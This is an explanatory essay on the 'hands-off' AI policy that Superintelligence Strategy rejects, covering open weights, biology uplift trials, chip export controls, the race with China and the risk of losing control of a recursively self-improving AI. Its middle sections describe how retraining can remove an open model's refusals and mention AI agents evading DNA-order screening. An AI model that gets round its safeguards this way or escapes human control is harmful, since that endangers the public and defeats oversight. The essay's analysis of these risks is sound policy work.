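# The "Hands-off" (YOLO) Strategy for AI and Why Superintelligence Strategy Rejects It

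## What the hands-off strategy is

Under the hands-off strategy, a government places no restrictions on the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), the chips they use, or the models they release. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gave the strategy this name and also called it "Move Fast and Break Things" and "YOLO" (you only live once). The paper rejects this strategy, along with a voluntary halt to AI development and a state-run project to monopolise the technology. It proposes instead to deter rival states from bids for AI dominance, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and build up national strength in chips and other areas where AI matters.

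Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* on 7 March 2025 and revised it on 14 April. Hendrycks was then director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, and an adviser to Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google. Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats AI as a national security problem and focuses mainly on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

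*Superintelligence Strategy* describes three threats. A rival state could use AI to gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over other countries' nuclear deterrents. "Rogue actors", the paper's term for terrorist groups and small pariah states, could use it to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid. And people could lose control of the AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarizes the dilemma for governments. A state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it and can then undermine its rivals' security, or loses control and endangers everyone.

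An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, including by training away its refusals to help with dangerous requests. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights are published and cannot be recalled.

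Training an AI model takes many specialised chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the number for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at roughly 25,000 and says a single future model could need millions by 2030. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known of these chips. Governments can use export controls to forbid certain foreign sales or require a licence for them. In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, Smith distinguishes American controls on China's access to chipmaking machines from controls on its access to the AI chips themselves, and the argument over the hands-off strategy is about the chip controls.

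That argument was still going on when the paper came out. The Biden administration had restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China in 2022, and in its last days it published the "AI diffusion rule", which would have extended controls to most countries from 15 May 2025. A week before that date, the new administration had signalled that it would repeal the rule and replace it with something simpler, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

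### The definition

Superintelligence Strategy defines the hands-off strategy in a single paragraph of section 3.4, which reviews existing proposals. According to the paper, proponents believe governments should require nothing of AI developers, not even tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because requirements would slow American companies and let China win. They also oppose export controls on AI chips, which they think companies should be free to sell to anyone who can pay, including adversaries, because controls would concentrate power and make a one-world government possible. Finally, they want American developers to keep publishing the weights of advanced models, because they believe AI helps defenders more than attackers, so no serious threat would arise even if China or terrorists used the models.

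Hendrycks and colleagues immediately conclude that, from the standpoint of national security, the hands-off approach is "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy". They give no further argument in that paragraph before turning to the moratorium.

*Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't explain its use of the word "coherent", but the parts of the hands-off strategy are in obvious tension. The reason for sparing developers is fear of China, yet the other two policies would supply China with chips and finished models. This would be a fair criticism of someone who holds all three positions, but a much weaker one if different people hold them for different reasons. It therefore matters who the proponents are, and the paper doesn't name any.

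### Who holds these positions

Marc Andreessen comes close to the hands-off strategy on developers and on weights. He co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI. His 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", as summarised in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, calls for large companies and startups to build AI aggressively without government interference, for open-source AI to spread without barriers, and for Western AI to dominate globally. When China comes up in Washington, he said in remarks reported by Fortune (2023), "It's a completely different conversation." He said officials who had wanted to restrain the companies then want them to win. This is partly an observation about what persuades politicians, but it is recognisably the reason that Hendrycks and colleagues give for the first part of the strategy. In *Beyond P(doom)*, his June 2026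 conversation with Girishankar, Andreessen still counted regulation among the main barriers to progress.

Andreessen fits the definition less well on concentrated power. In his essay, he warns of a cartel of big AI companies that use exaggerated claims of risk to win government protection from competitors. His concern is domestic monopoly rather than one-world government, and his plan includes nothing on chip exports. He also gives the state a role, since he wants governments to work with companies on managing risks.

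*Superintelligence Strategy* quotes Andreessen in a different chapter, on protecting model weights. The text calls him only an "AI venture capitalist", but the reference list names him. The paper does not connect the remark to the hands-off strategy, so it is weak evidence of whom Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind when they described that strategy.

His colleague Martin Casado fought California's SB 1047, the best-known attempt to require tests, which would have made developers of large models meet safety-testing and risk-mitigation requirements. Fortune (2024) called him a particularly forceful voice among the investors who opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his op-ed *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst* (2024), Casado wrote that advocates of "common-sense AI regulation" had breathed a sigh of relief. He opposed this testing requirement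 but presented himself as a supporter of regulation in general. His stated view is therefore not "no requirements", though one can doubt how much regulation he would find sensible.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is a prominent critic of the chip export controls. Nvidia had designed a processor to comply with the 2022 limits, but the Trump administration restricted that one too in April 2025. By October, Huang was complaining that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone "from 95% market share to 0%" (Fortune, 2025). He added that about half of the world's AI researchers are in China and that it is "a mistake to not have those researchers build AI on American technology". His large commercial interest is no reason to dismiss this argument, but the argument is about revenue and American influence over what Chinese engineers build on, not about world government. He also asked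 for a more nuanced policy than all-or-nothing restrictions, not for the removal of every control.

Huang was still making the case in April 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Jensen Huang*, where he also defended open models. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, he said that "the ecosystem needs open models" and called open source vital to cybersecurity, which is close to the claim that AI favours defenders. Huang and Andreessen are each near two of the three positions, but not the same two.

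The one-world-government argument is much harder to attribute to anyone in particular. The closest example is an op-ed, *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, which objects to building policy controls into chips because a government, in practice the American one, would then have ultimate control over AI development. Otherwise, the people who describe the argument tend to be those who think it silly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, mentions a "small extremist minority" who see ordinary chip controls as a step towards global totalitarian surveillance. Hendrycks, in Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), predicted that some political factions would respond to even basic reporting rules with the accusation that "you're trying to take over the world".

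Mowshowitz thinks some people hold all three views. He calls the full position "pure anarchism" and says it is remarkably popular among people who are loud on Twitter, though he names nobody. Prominent figures fit it only partly at best. The strategy in section 3.4 looks like a composite of an investor's case against regulation, a chip maker's case for exports and a fear of tyranny that circulates online.

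This weakens the charge of incoherence. Huang, for one, can answer it because he thinks selling chips to China helps America win. But I don't think Hendrycks and colleagues are attacking a straw man. If investors defeat the testing rules and chip makers defeat the export controls, a government could end up with no restrictions even if no official wants that. The policy would have the same consequences whether or not anyone had believed in all of it.

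### Neighbouring positions and hard cases

A policy of no restrictions sits at the very bottom of any scale like the table of Low, Medium and High Control in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper's own proposals for developers are not far above that. The paper rejects licensing for AI and favours liability, under which a company pays for harm it carelessly causes. For AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, it proposes a few basic legal duties, such as reasonable care towards the public and a duty not to lie, and would leave much of the rest to the market. It also sees benefits in open-weight models, but would keep the weights of the most advanced systems from rogue actors.

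In the Frazier interview, Hendrycks said companies should have to test their models for malicious uses before a release, which he thought would take "like a week or something like that". He also said they should report to Washington whatever they report to the European Union. He called the added burden of liability "totally reasonable". The gap between what the authors and a moderate opponent of regulation would require of developers is therefore a short list of mandatory tests and disclosures.

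*Superintelligence Strategy* goes further on chips, and compares high-end chips to fissile material. Even here, its dispute with Huang is narrower than it looks. In his commentary *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Hendrycks distinguishes denying chips to terrorists and rogue states from denying them to powerful countries. He writes that the second is "worth considering", but the paper concentrates on the first. The paper rejects selling chips to whoever can pay, but a person could accept its central chip measure, knowing where the chips are and stopping smuggling to rogue actors, and still favour large licensed sales to China.

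A government that requires no tests but restricts chip exports is not hands-off under this definition, because it keeps one of the three kinds of restriction. The United States has been somewhere near this position. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), in June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, and two members of Congress had a bipartisan bill in draft. The order's framework for developers was "voluntary". Chip controls stayed in place, though China specialists argued that year over whether Congress should limit how far President Trump could loosen them (ChinaTalk, *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*).

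In the same month, according to the Economic Security Project, an American advocacy group, the Commerce Department invoked export-control powers, on contested legal authority, to make the AI company Anthropic shut down its most capable models worldwide three days after launch. That was not a hands-off action. A government can call its approach voluntary and decline to write rules, yet still intervene drastically, and a developer may well find that harder to plan around than a mandatory test.

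The more difficult case is opposing new AI laws while enforcing existing ones, which is roughly a16z's current position. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, from December 2025, a16z writes that AI is "not a 'get out of jail free' card" and that criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law should all apply to it. The firm would also let states enforce their own laws against harmful uses and, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*, would create a federal office to study AI's security capabilities. A model statute in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* similarly keeps general law in force during a three-year "learning period" and adds transparency rules for the most advanced developers.

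A government that enforces liability is not literally hands-off, because liability restricts developers. Hendrycks himself says it will "add some restrictions" to AI models. But liability works mainly after the harm, through the threat of having to pay. That may be enough for fraud or a defective product, but it probably isn't for an engineered epidemic, because the damages could exceed anything a company could pay and the victims would already be dead. A government that relied on liability alone, with no tests for weapons capabilities and no limits on chips or weights, would be fairly strict about other harms but hands-off towards the disasters that worry Hendrycks and colleagues.

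The most developed position close to the hands-off strategy is "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took decades to spread, and they expect people to stay in control throughout. This resembles the hands-off strategy's premise that AI is a technology like others. They also oppose attempts to limit who can have powerful models, because they think such limits are hard to enforce and concentrate power. But they still want governments to act, with public money for research on risks, incident reporting, transparency from developers, and above all stronger defences for likely targets of attack, such as computer networks and public health. Much of their disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is therefore about whether those defences can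 keep up once anyone can download a powerful model.

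## Does open access to powerful AI help attackers or defenders?

The case for publishing model weights rests on the claim that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is false for the attacks that could kill the most people. They make their argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*'s discussion of terrorism, its chapter on nonproliferation and its answers to likely questions, and it has five steps:

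1. AI lowers the skill a person needs to make a biological weapon or to attack infrastructure such as a power grid.
2. Attackers have the advantage in both fields, so people are less safe if everyone has the same AI. The paper's word for this is "offence-dominant".
3. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication.
4. The threat of retaliation restrains states but does little to restrain terrorists.
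5. Governments must therefore keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from rogue actors, which the paper calls nonproliferation.

Few people dispute that published weights can't be recalled or that terrorists are hard to deter. Helen Toner replied directly to the paper in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that AI could make such attacks much easier, that some people would try them and that society isn't ready. But she rejects the paper's conclusion, because it also requires that limits on access work reasonably well and have fewer drawbacks than the alternatives.

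### Where attackers have the advantage

Hendrycks and colleagues give a separate reason for each field. A pathogen can replicate and spread faster than anyone can develop and distribute a cure. Infrastructure operators often leave known software flaws unpatched for years. *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges that frequently updated software, such as Google's Chrome browser, is more resilient. If an AI model finds a flaw in Chrome, Google can quickly fix it and send the fix to users.

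The proponents' claim could therefore be right about browsers and wrong about water plants, even if attackers and defenders have the same model in both cases, because the outcome depends on how fast a repair reaches everything that needs it. For a new disease, the repair means vaccinating hundreds of millions of people.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that defenders have the advantage in software. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that defenders can search their own systems and fix flaws before attackers find them. Google, for example, has added language models to its tools for testing open-source software. In a 2026 essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they write that automated tools have been far better than humans at finding flaws for years, and that these tools became mainly defensive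 even though anyone could download them. But they also list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended. On infrastructure, the two sides mostly agree about the facts but disagree about what to do.

Even where AI favours defenders, open weights may not, because defenders can often use a closed model through a company's service. The case for publishing weights therefore depends on what else defenders gain, such as lower cost, or privacy for a hospital that can't send its data elsewhere. They also gain independence from the supplier, which matters given that Washington made Anthropic shut down its best models in June 2026. Attackers gain a model whose refusals they can remove, and they need no account that a company could suspend. Whether defenders or attackers gain more probably varies by field.

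### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

Suppose a company has a model with the skill of an expert virologist. This scenario is realistic. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 test on which a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists at practical troubleshooting, even within their own specialities.

While the company keeps the weights, it can check who its customers are and limit the virology functions to, for example, staff of recognised laboratories. It can also filter requests and answers. People can get around these checks by using someone else's identity or disguising a question, and 89.6% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses, despite the safeguards. But when the company learns that something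 has gone wrong, it can still close an account, tighten the filters or withdraw the model.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, so identity checks no longer matter and the company can't suspend users. The filters are separate programs, so users can run the model without them. The model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests is part of the weights, but users can train it away. The company can release a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one.

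Open access relies heavily on models refusing harmful requests. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's first open-weight model refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over many kinds of harm, and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures are respectable, but they don't cover copies of the model that others have retrained.

Some protections remain after a model is openly released. A developer can try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model before publishing it. Running a large model also takes a lot of memory. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, so its weights fill about 250 gigabytes even at four bits each, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. This would stop a casual user, but probably not someone who can rent a server. Safeguards outside the model, such as a DNA supplier's checks on its orders or a government's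 vaccine programme, still work.

A company can publish a model later but can't take back one it has already published, which is a good reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous the model is. This reason is weaker once an equally capable model is freely available, because another one adds little danger. Reflection AI describes Beam as competitive with GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model. If Chinese developers publish models at a given level of capability, an American ban on publishing similar ones does very little to keep that capability from terrorists. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for the first model to cross a dangerous threshold, and it requires other countries to hold back too.

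### How much AI helps amateurs in biology

The largest laboratory trial so far found that AI helped novices much less than forecasters had expected. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with minimal laboratory experience who had eight weeks in a laboratory in summer 2025. The researchers randomly assigned half to use the internet without AI and half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

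*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the trial. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts were 27% completion with AI and 12% without. The forecasters overestimated both the effect of AI and how well amateurs would do in general.

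So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a meaningful effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. More of the people with AI reached almost every intermediate step, and 69% of them grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55% of those without AI. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in manual technique.

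AI helped far more with work done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had no AI and just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models alone often beat the novices using them, so people more skilled at using AI would presumably have done better. The lead authors worked at Scale AI, the company Wang ran when *Superintelligence Strategy* came out. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, also judges that AI may help considerably more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

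People with basic university training in biology may be better to study than complete novices. The review suggests that they could benefit more from AI because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A terrorist group might well recruit such a person. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also studied novices, who were Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience. There is still little evidence about how AI affects the lab work of moderately skilled people.

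On this evidence, the models of mid-2025 gave amateurs a lot of knowledge but not much practical skill, so the first step of the misuse argument was only partly true at the time. This is somewhat reassuring about models of that generation, which are more than a year old, but much less so about their successors. The September review reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. A developer who relies on the 2025 trial to publish a much stronger model can't withdraw it if the next trial gets a different result.

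### What the rise in cyberattacks shows

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

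A proponent of open weights can fairly argue from that last finding that if ordinary precautions stop AI-assisted attacks, the sensible response is to take them. Some of the attackers had also used resold access, so keeping weights secret doesn't stop criminals from using a model. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that attacks rose anyway because many organisations don't follow good practice, which is what they claim about infrastructure. A company that discovers resold access can also cut it off, but nobody can cut off access to an open model.

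The finding doesn't show how many attacks would have happened without open models, and it covers familiar kinds of attack, not one that causes a national blackout. It supports only the modest conclusion that open models make it easier to attack badly defended targets, while well-defended ones have so far mostly withstood attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, as early internet worms briefly did. Such a disruption would do more harm to a hospital than to an online shop.

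### Building resilience instead

Narayanan and Kapoor would prioritise resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that safeguards inside a model are bound to be weak because the model usually lacks information about how its output will be used. A persuasive email could be marketing or part of a fraud. Email filters and secure browsers help protect people from fraud whichever model the criminal used. In biology, the equivalents are checks on orders of synthetic DNA and control of dangerous materials. They also think nonproliferation makes society fragile. A government that relies on keeping models secret has no other defence when someone steals the weights or finds a cheap way to train an equivalent.

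This objection is largely right about what governments should build. It also suggests a better version of the hands-off strategy than the one Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which a government leaves AI developers, chips and models entirely alone but spends heavily on vaccines, disease surveillance and security for hospitals. The strategy's definition allows this spending.

The argument is less convincing as a reason to do without limits on models. Narayanan and Kapoor write that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already online. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this claim. Their comparison group had the internet, and AI still made a large difference on computer-based tasks. In the Hong trial, where people had to do the work by hand, the groups with and without AI finished about equally often. Narayanan and Kapoor's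 point therefore depends on practical skill remaining the obstacle. AI may also weaken some of the defences they recommend. According to the *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* review, every AI agent in one test outperformed the median expert on a set of tasks that included evading DNA-order screening.

It is also uncertain whether anyone will do the work that resilience requires. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming and blame a policymaking process with too many veto points. Resilience needs action from legislatures, agencies, hospitals and utilities, while limiting a few developers needs far fewer people to act. They regard the relative ease of such limits as a temptation to resist, but if the defences are years away, it is also a reason to be careful about what developers publish in the meantime. The two approaches can be combined. In *Societal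 Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already proposed adaptation as a complement to limits on AI, arguing that limits become harder to maintain as developers multiply.

### How much time restrictions buy

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes three nonproliferation measures. Governments would track advanced AI chips to keep them from rogue actors, partly through firmware, the basic software built into a chip. Developers would protect the weights of dangerous models from theft. They would also add technical safeguards that make a model less useful for an attack.

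Toner doubts that this can work for long. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. She estimates that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. Enforcement would become steadily more intrusive and less effective.

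She proposes instead treating the time between the first dangerous model and its widespread availability as an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She favours limited measures to lengthen the buffer, including the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that restrictions only provide more time, so much of the remaining disagreement is about how long to keep restricting and how much intrusion to accept.

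How much the buffer helps depends on its length. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. That might be enough for a software company to fix its worst flaws, but it isn't enough to rebuild a hospital's computer systems or prepare vaccine factories. Even a short delay can still be worthwhile, because a government that has started on those projects benefits more from each extra month, and delaying the publication of one dangerous model is much less burdensome than imposing permanent restrictions. Toner admits that her plan could also fail, especially if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together.

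Toner's argument weakens the case for chip tracking more than the case for limits on weights. Tracking can make it harder for a pariah state or a well-funded group to assemble a large cluster, but it can't do much about a group that runs a downloaded model on a handful of chips. Toner calls export controls "useless" for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement. If developers publish a model's weights, attackers don't have to train their own, so chip tracking loses most of its benefit against terrorists. Terrorism alone is a weak reason to build a large tracking system, though chip tracking may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as verifying agreements between states.

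### Who would control the chips and models

Restrictions also give power to whoever administers them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect nonproliferation to leave the best models with a few companies, whose staff would be the only people able to study them closely. They also fear that government control would gradually expand. To keep dangerous models from spreading, officials would have to restrict open weights, then perhaps require approval for every release, and each new technology would bring the same demands. They recall that the US government once put export controls on encryption software, which later made online banking and shopping possible, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some.

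This example shows that officials can misjudge a technology's value, but encryption is mainly defensive, and a model with expert virology skill may not be as benign. A chip registry has a similar problem, because records that help the state find smuggled chips would also show it who can train a rival model or one it dislikes.

Hendrycks and colleagues have two partial answers. They prefer liability to licensing, so developers wouldn't need an official's permission for each model. They also propose giving citizens shares of compute, the computing power that AI runs on, so that the benefits don't all go to data centre owners.

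Liability leaves the market open to newcomers, but it comes too late to prevent an epidemic. Somebody would still have to decide beforehand which weights are too dangerous to publish, and that person would have much the same power over developers of open models as a licensing office. Shares of compute might spread wealth and let more people run their own models. But they wouldn't give anyone access to a restricted model, and a government that allocates the shares and tracks the chips could presumably take the shares away.

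These answers therefore don't suffice, although the paper's focus on rogue actors and mass-casualty attacks makes its proposal narrower than the regime Kapoor and Narayanan fear. The proposal would need limits on the restrictions themselves. A law could name the capabilities it covers, let developers appeal to a court, guarantee outside researchers access to restricted models, and set conditions for when restrictions expire. For example, a restriction on publishing a virology model might end once DNA suppliers reliably screen all orders and governments have adequate vaccines and protective equipment, or earlier if an equally capable model is already available from abroad.

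## The race with China and the risk of losing control

The best argument for the hands-off strategy is that testing and reporting rules slow American companies down, Chinese companies won't wait for them, and so China gets the most powerful AI first. Andreessen wrote in his 2023 essay that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance", a line quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every field of thought.) If he is right, a rule that prevents some accidents but loses the lead isn't worth having, because a government that comes second won't have much say in how safely anyone uses the technology.

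The strength of this argument depends on how long the rules delay a release. If Hendrycks is right that testing a model for malicious uses takes about a week, testing would barely reduce a lead of several months. A year-long wait for a license could eliminate it. China also regulates AI releases. Since August 2023, it has required a security assessment, largely of political content, before companies offer many generative AI services to the public. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of American ones.

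### Can selling chips to China help America win?

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a government that wants to win the race prioritizes avoiding rules that slow its own developers and trying to slow its competitors. The hands-off strategy serves the first priority but works against the second, which is probably why Hendrycks and colleagues call it incoherent. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance is the greatest risk of AI has a strong reason to support export controls, which cost Nvidia a great deal but American AI developers very little.

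Huang replies that sales keep Chinese engineers working with American technology. He has a point, since programmers spend years learning the software that goes with Nvidia's chips. But if the purpose of keeping China dependent is to let Washington threaten to cut off supply in a crisis, his reply doesn't fit the hands-off strategy. Cutting off supply is an export control, and a government that has promised to let companies sell to anyone who can pay has given up the threat of imposing one.

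Perhaps the hope is only that customers of American chip makers will keep trailing American AI developers. The Chinese company DeepSeek is evidence against this, because it used American chips to catch up. It trained V3, the basis of the R1 model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.

China also seems unwilling to remain dependent. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the American controls on AI chips. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Huang can fairly answer that the controls made Chinese buyers distrust American supply, and the controls probably did speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. But a country that subsidises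 its own chips is likely to use foreign ones only until its own are good enough. Sales would then delay the loss of the Chinese market, and Chinese developers would have more computing power in the meantime.

Open weights are a weaker example of incoherence, at least for now. Reflection AI's Beam gave Chinese developers little they lacked, because they already had a comparable open model of their own. Publishing the weights of OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models would give away much more.

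Someone could consistently support the strategy if they believed that American companies would win even if their Chinese competitors had the same chips and could start from the same models. But anyone that confident has little reason to fear that a week of testing would lose the race.

### How a race raises the risk that governments accept

Hendrycks and colleagues also think the race endangers everyone, whoever is ahead. Their main concern is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which a population of AI systems designs its successors. In its *Technical primer* of November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute calls this recursive self-improvement. The institute distinguishes full automation from current practice, in which companies delegate a growing share of research tasks to AI while people set the priorities and judge the results.

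*Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Ten thousand copies of it would provide the raw labour of a million researchers. Even if research as a whole went only ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year.

The drop from a million to ten is plausible because researchers have to wait for experiments. If training runs that extra researchers couldn't speed up took a tenth of the time needed to build a better model, even infinitely fast researchers could make the whole process only ten times faster. At that pace, AI would advance as much during a six-month government review as it used to in five years.

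Hendrycks and colleagues give three reasons why people would probably lose control. The first AI systems in the chain have to be safe, yet current safeguards are only partly reliable. Nobody can test the later stages at full scale without risking a loss of control. And if control is lost, there may be no way back to an earlier, safer state. They judge, without calculating a probability, that with "a full-throttle intelligence recursion, losing control is highly likely and the default".

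A government might start a recursion despite the danger because it thinks losing to a rival would be nearly as bad as losing control. Suppose it scores its own victory at 100, life under a dominant rival at 80 and a loss of control at 0. If it expects to win by starting a recursion and keeping control, and to lose by holding back, it does better by starting whenever it puts the risk of losing control below 20%. If it scored defeat at 99, it would accept a risk of only 1%. Rivalry therefore raises the risk a government will accept, even if nobody's opinion of the technology changes.

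Without coordination, each state acts on its own estimate of the danger. Nobody can measure the risk, so these estimates will differ, and the most optimistic government is likely to proceed first. Its optimism may be mistaken, and a failure would harm other states too, including those that had refused to take the risk.

The risk also grows with the number of projects. Suppose two independent projects each have a 10% chance of losing control. The chance that both stay in control is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the chance of at least one failure is 19%. With five such projects, it is 41%. If the projects share the same flawed safety method, they will tend to fail together, and the chance of at least one failure will be lower, but it can't fall below the 10% risk of a single project.

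Hendrycks and colleagues address this argument to states, but under the hands-off strategy companies would decide whether to start. These companies would have competitors at home as well as in China, and they would not have to show anyone their estimates of the risk. Unrestricted chip sales and open weights would also put more projects in a position to start.

### Compton's three in a million

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in a race might tolerate a "double-digit" risk of losing control. They contrast this with the first atomic bomb, which some physicists feared might ignite the atmosphere. In their telling, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk was acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times that. Both figures are risks that someone might accept, not estimates of the actual danger.

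The history is less certain than this suggests. The number comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote up in 1959, fourteen years after the test. Compton gave no threshold in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956). He wrote that he and Oppenheimer had agreed that nobody should make the bomb unless they had firmly concluded that it could not explode the air or the sea. Hans Bethe, who worked on the early calculations, later insisted that ignition was impossible and was not a matter of probability.

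*Superintelligence Strategy* also places the fear after the defeat of Nazi Germany, but Compton's conversation with Oppenheimer took place in 1942, when American physicists thought Germany might be ahead. Compton wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. The earlier date strengthens Hendrycks and colleagues' argument, because it means Compton refused the risk in the middle of a race.

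Compton's threshold of three in a million is less useful as a guide to AI policy. The physicists could calculate whether burning air would lose energy faster than it released it. No comparable calculation exists for an intelligence recursion, so nobody could show that the risk was below the threshold, or even below 1%. In practice, applying the threshold would mean not starting a recursion at all.

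### How far AI has automated AI research

No company has reported an intelligence recursion, but AI now does a substantial part of the research. In *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), OpenAI measured how often its agents complete the research tasks that staff give them. Between March and October, the estimated success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

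The agents' success also varies by task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' research judgement. Of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, they credited all to people, but they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

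*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether AI could make a discovery from start to finish. Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a better way to train a model. It compared their results with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but 15% once Epoch accounted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had apparently memorised the human paper did better but still couldn't match the human result, so the difficulty lay in carrying out an idea as well as in having one.

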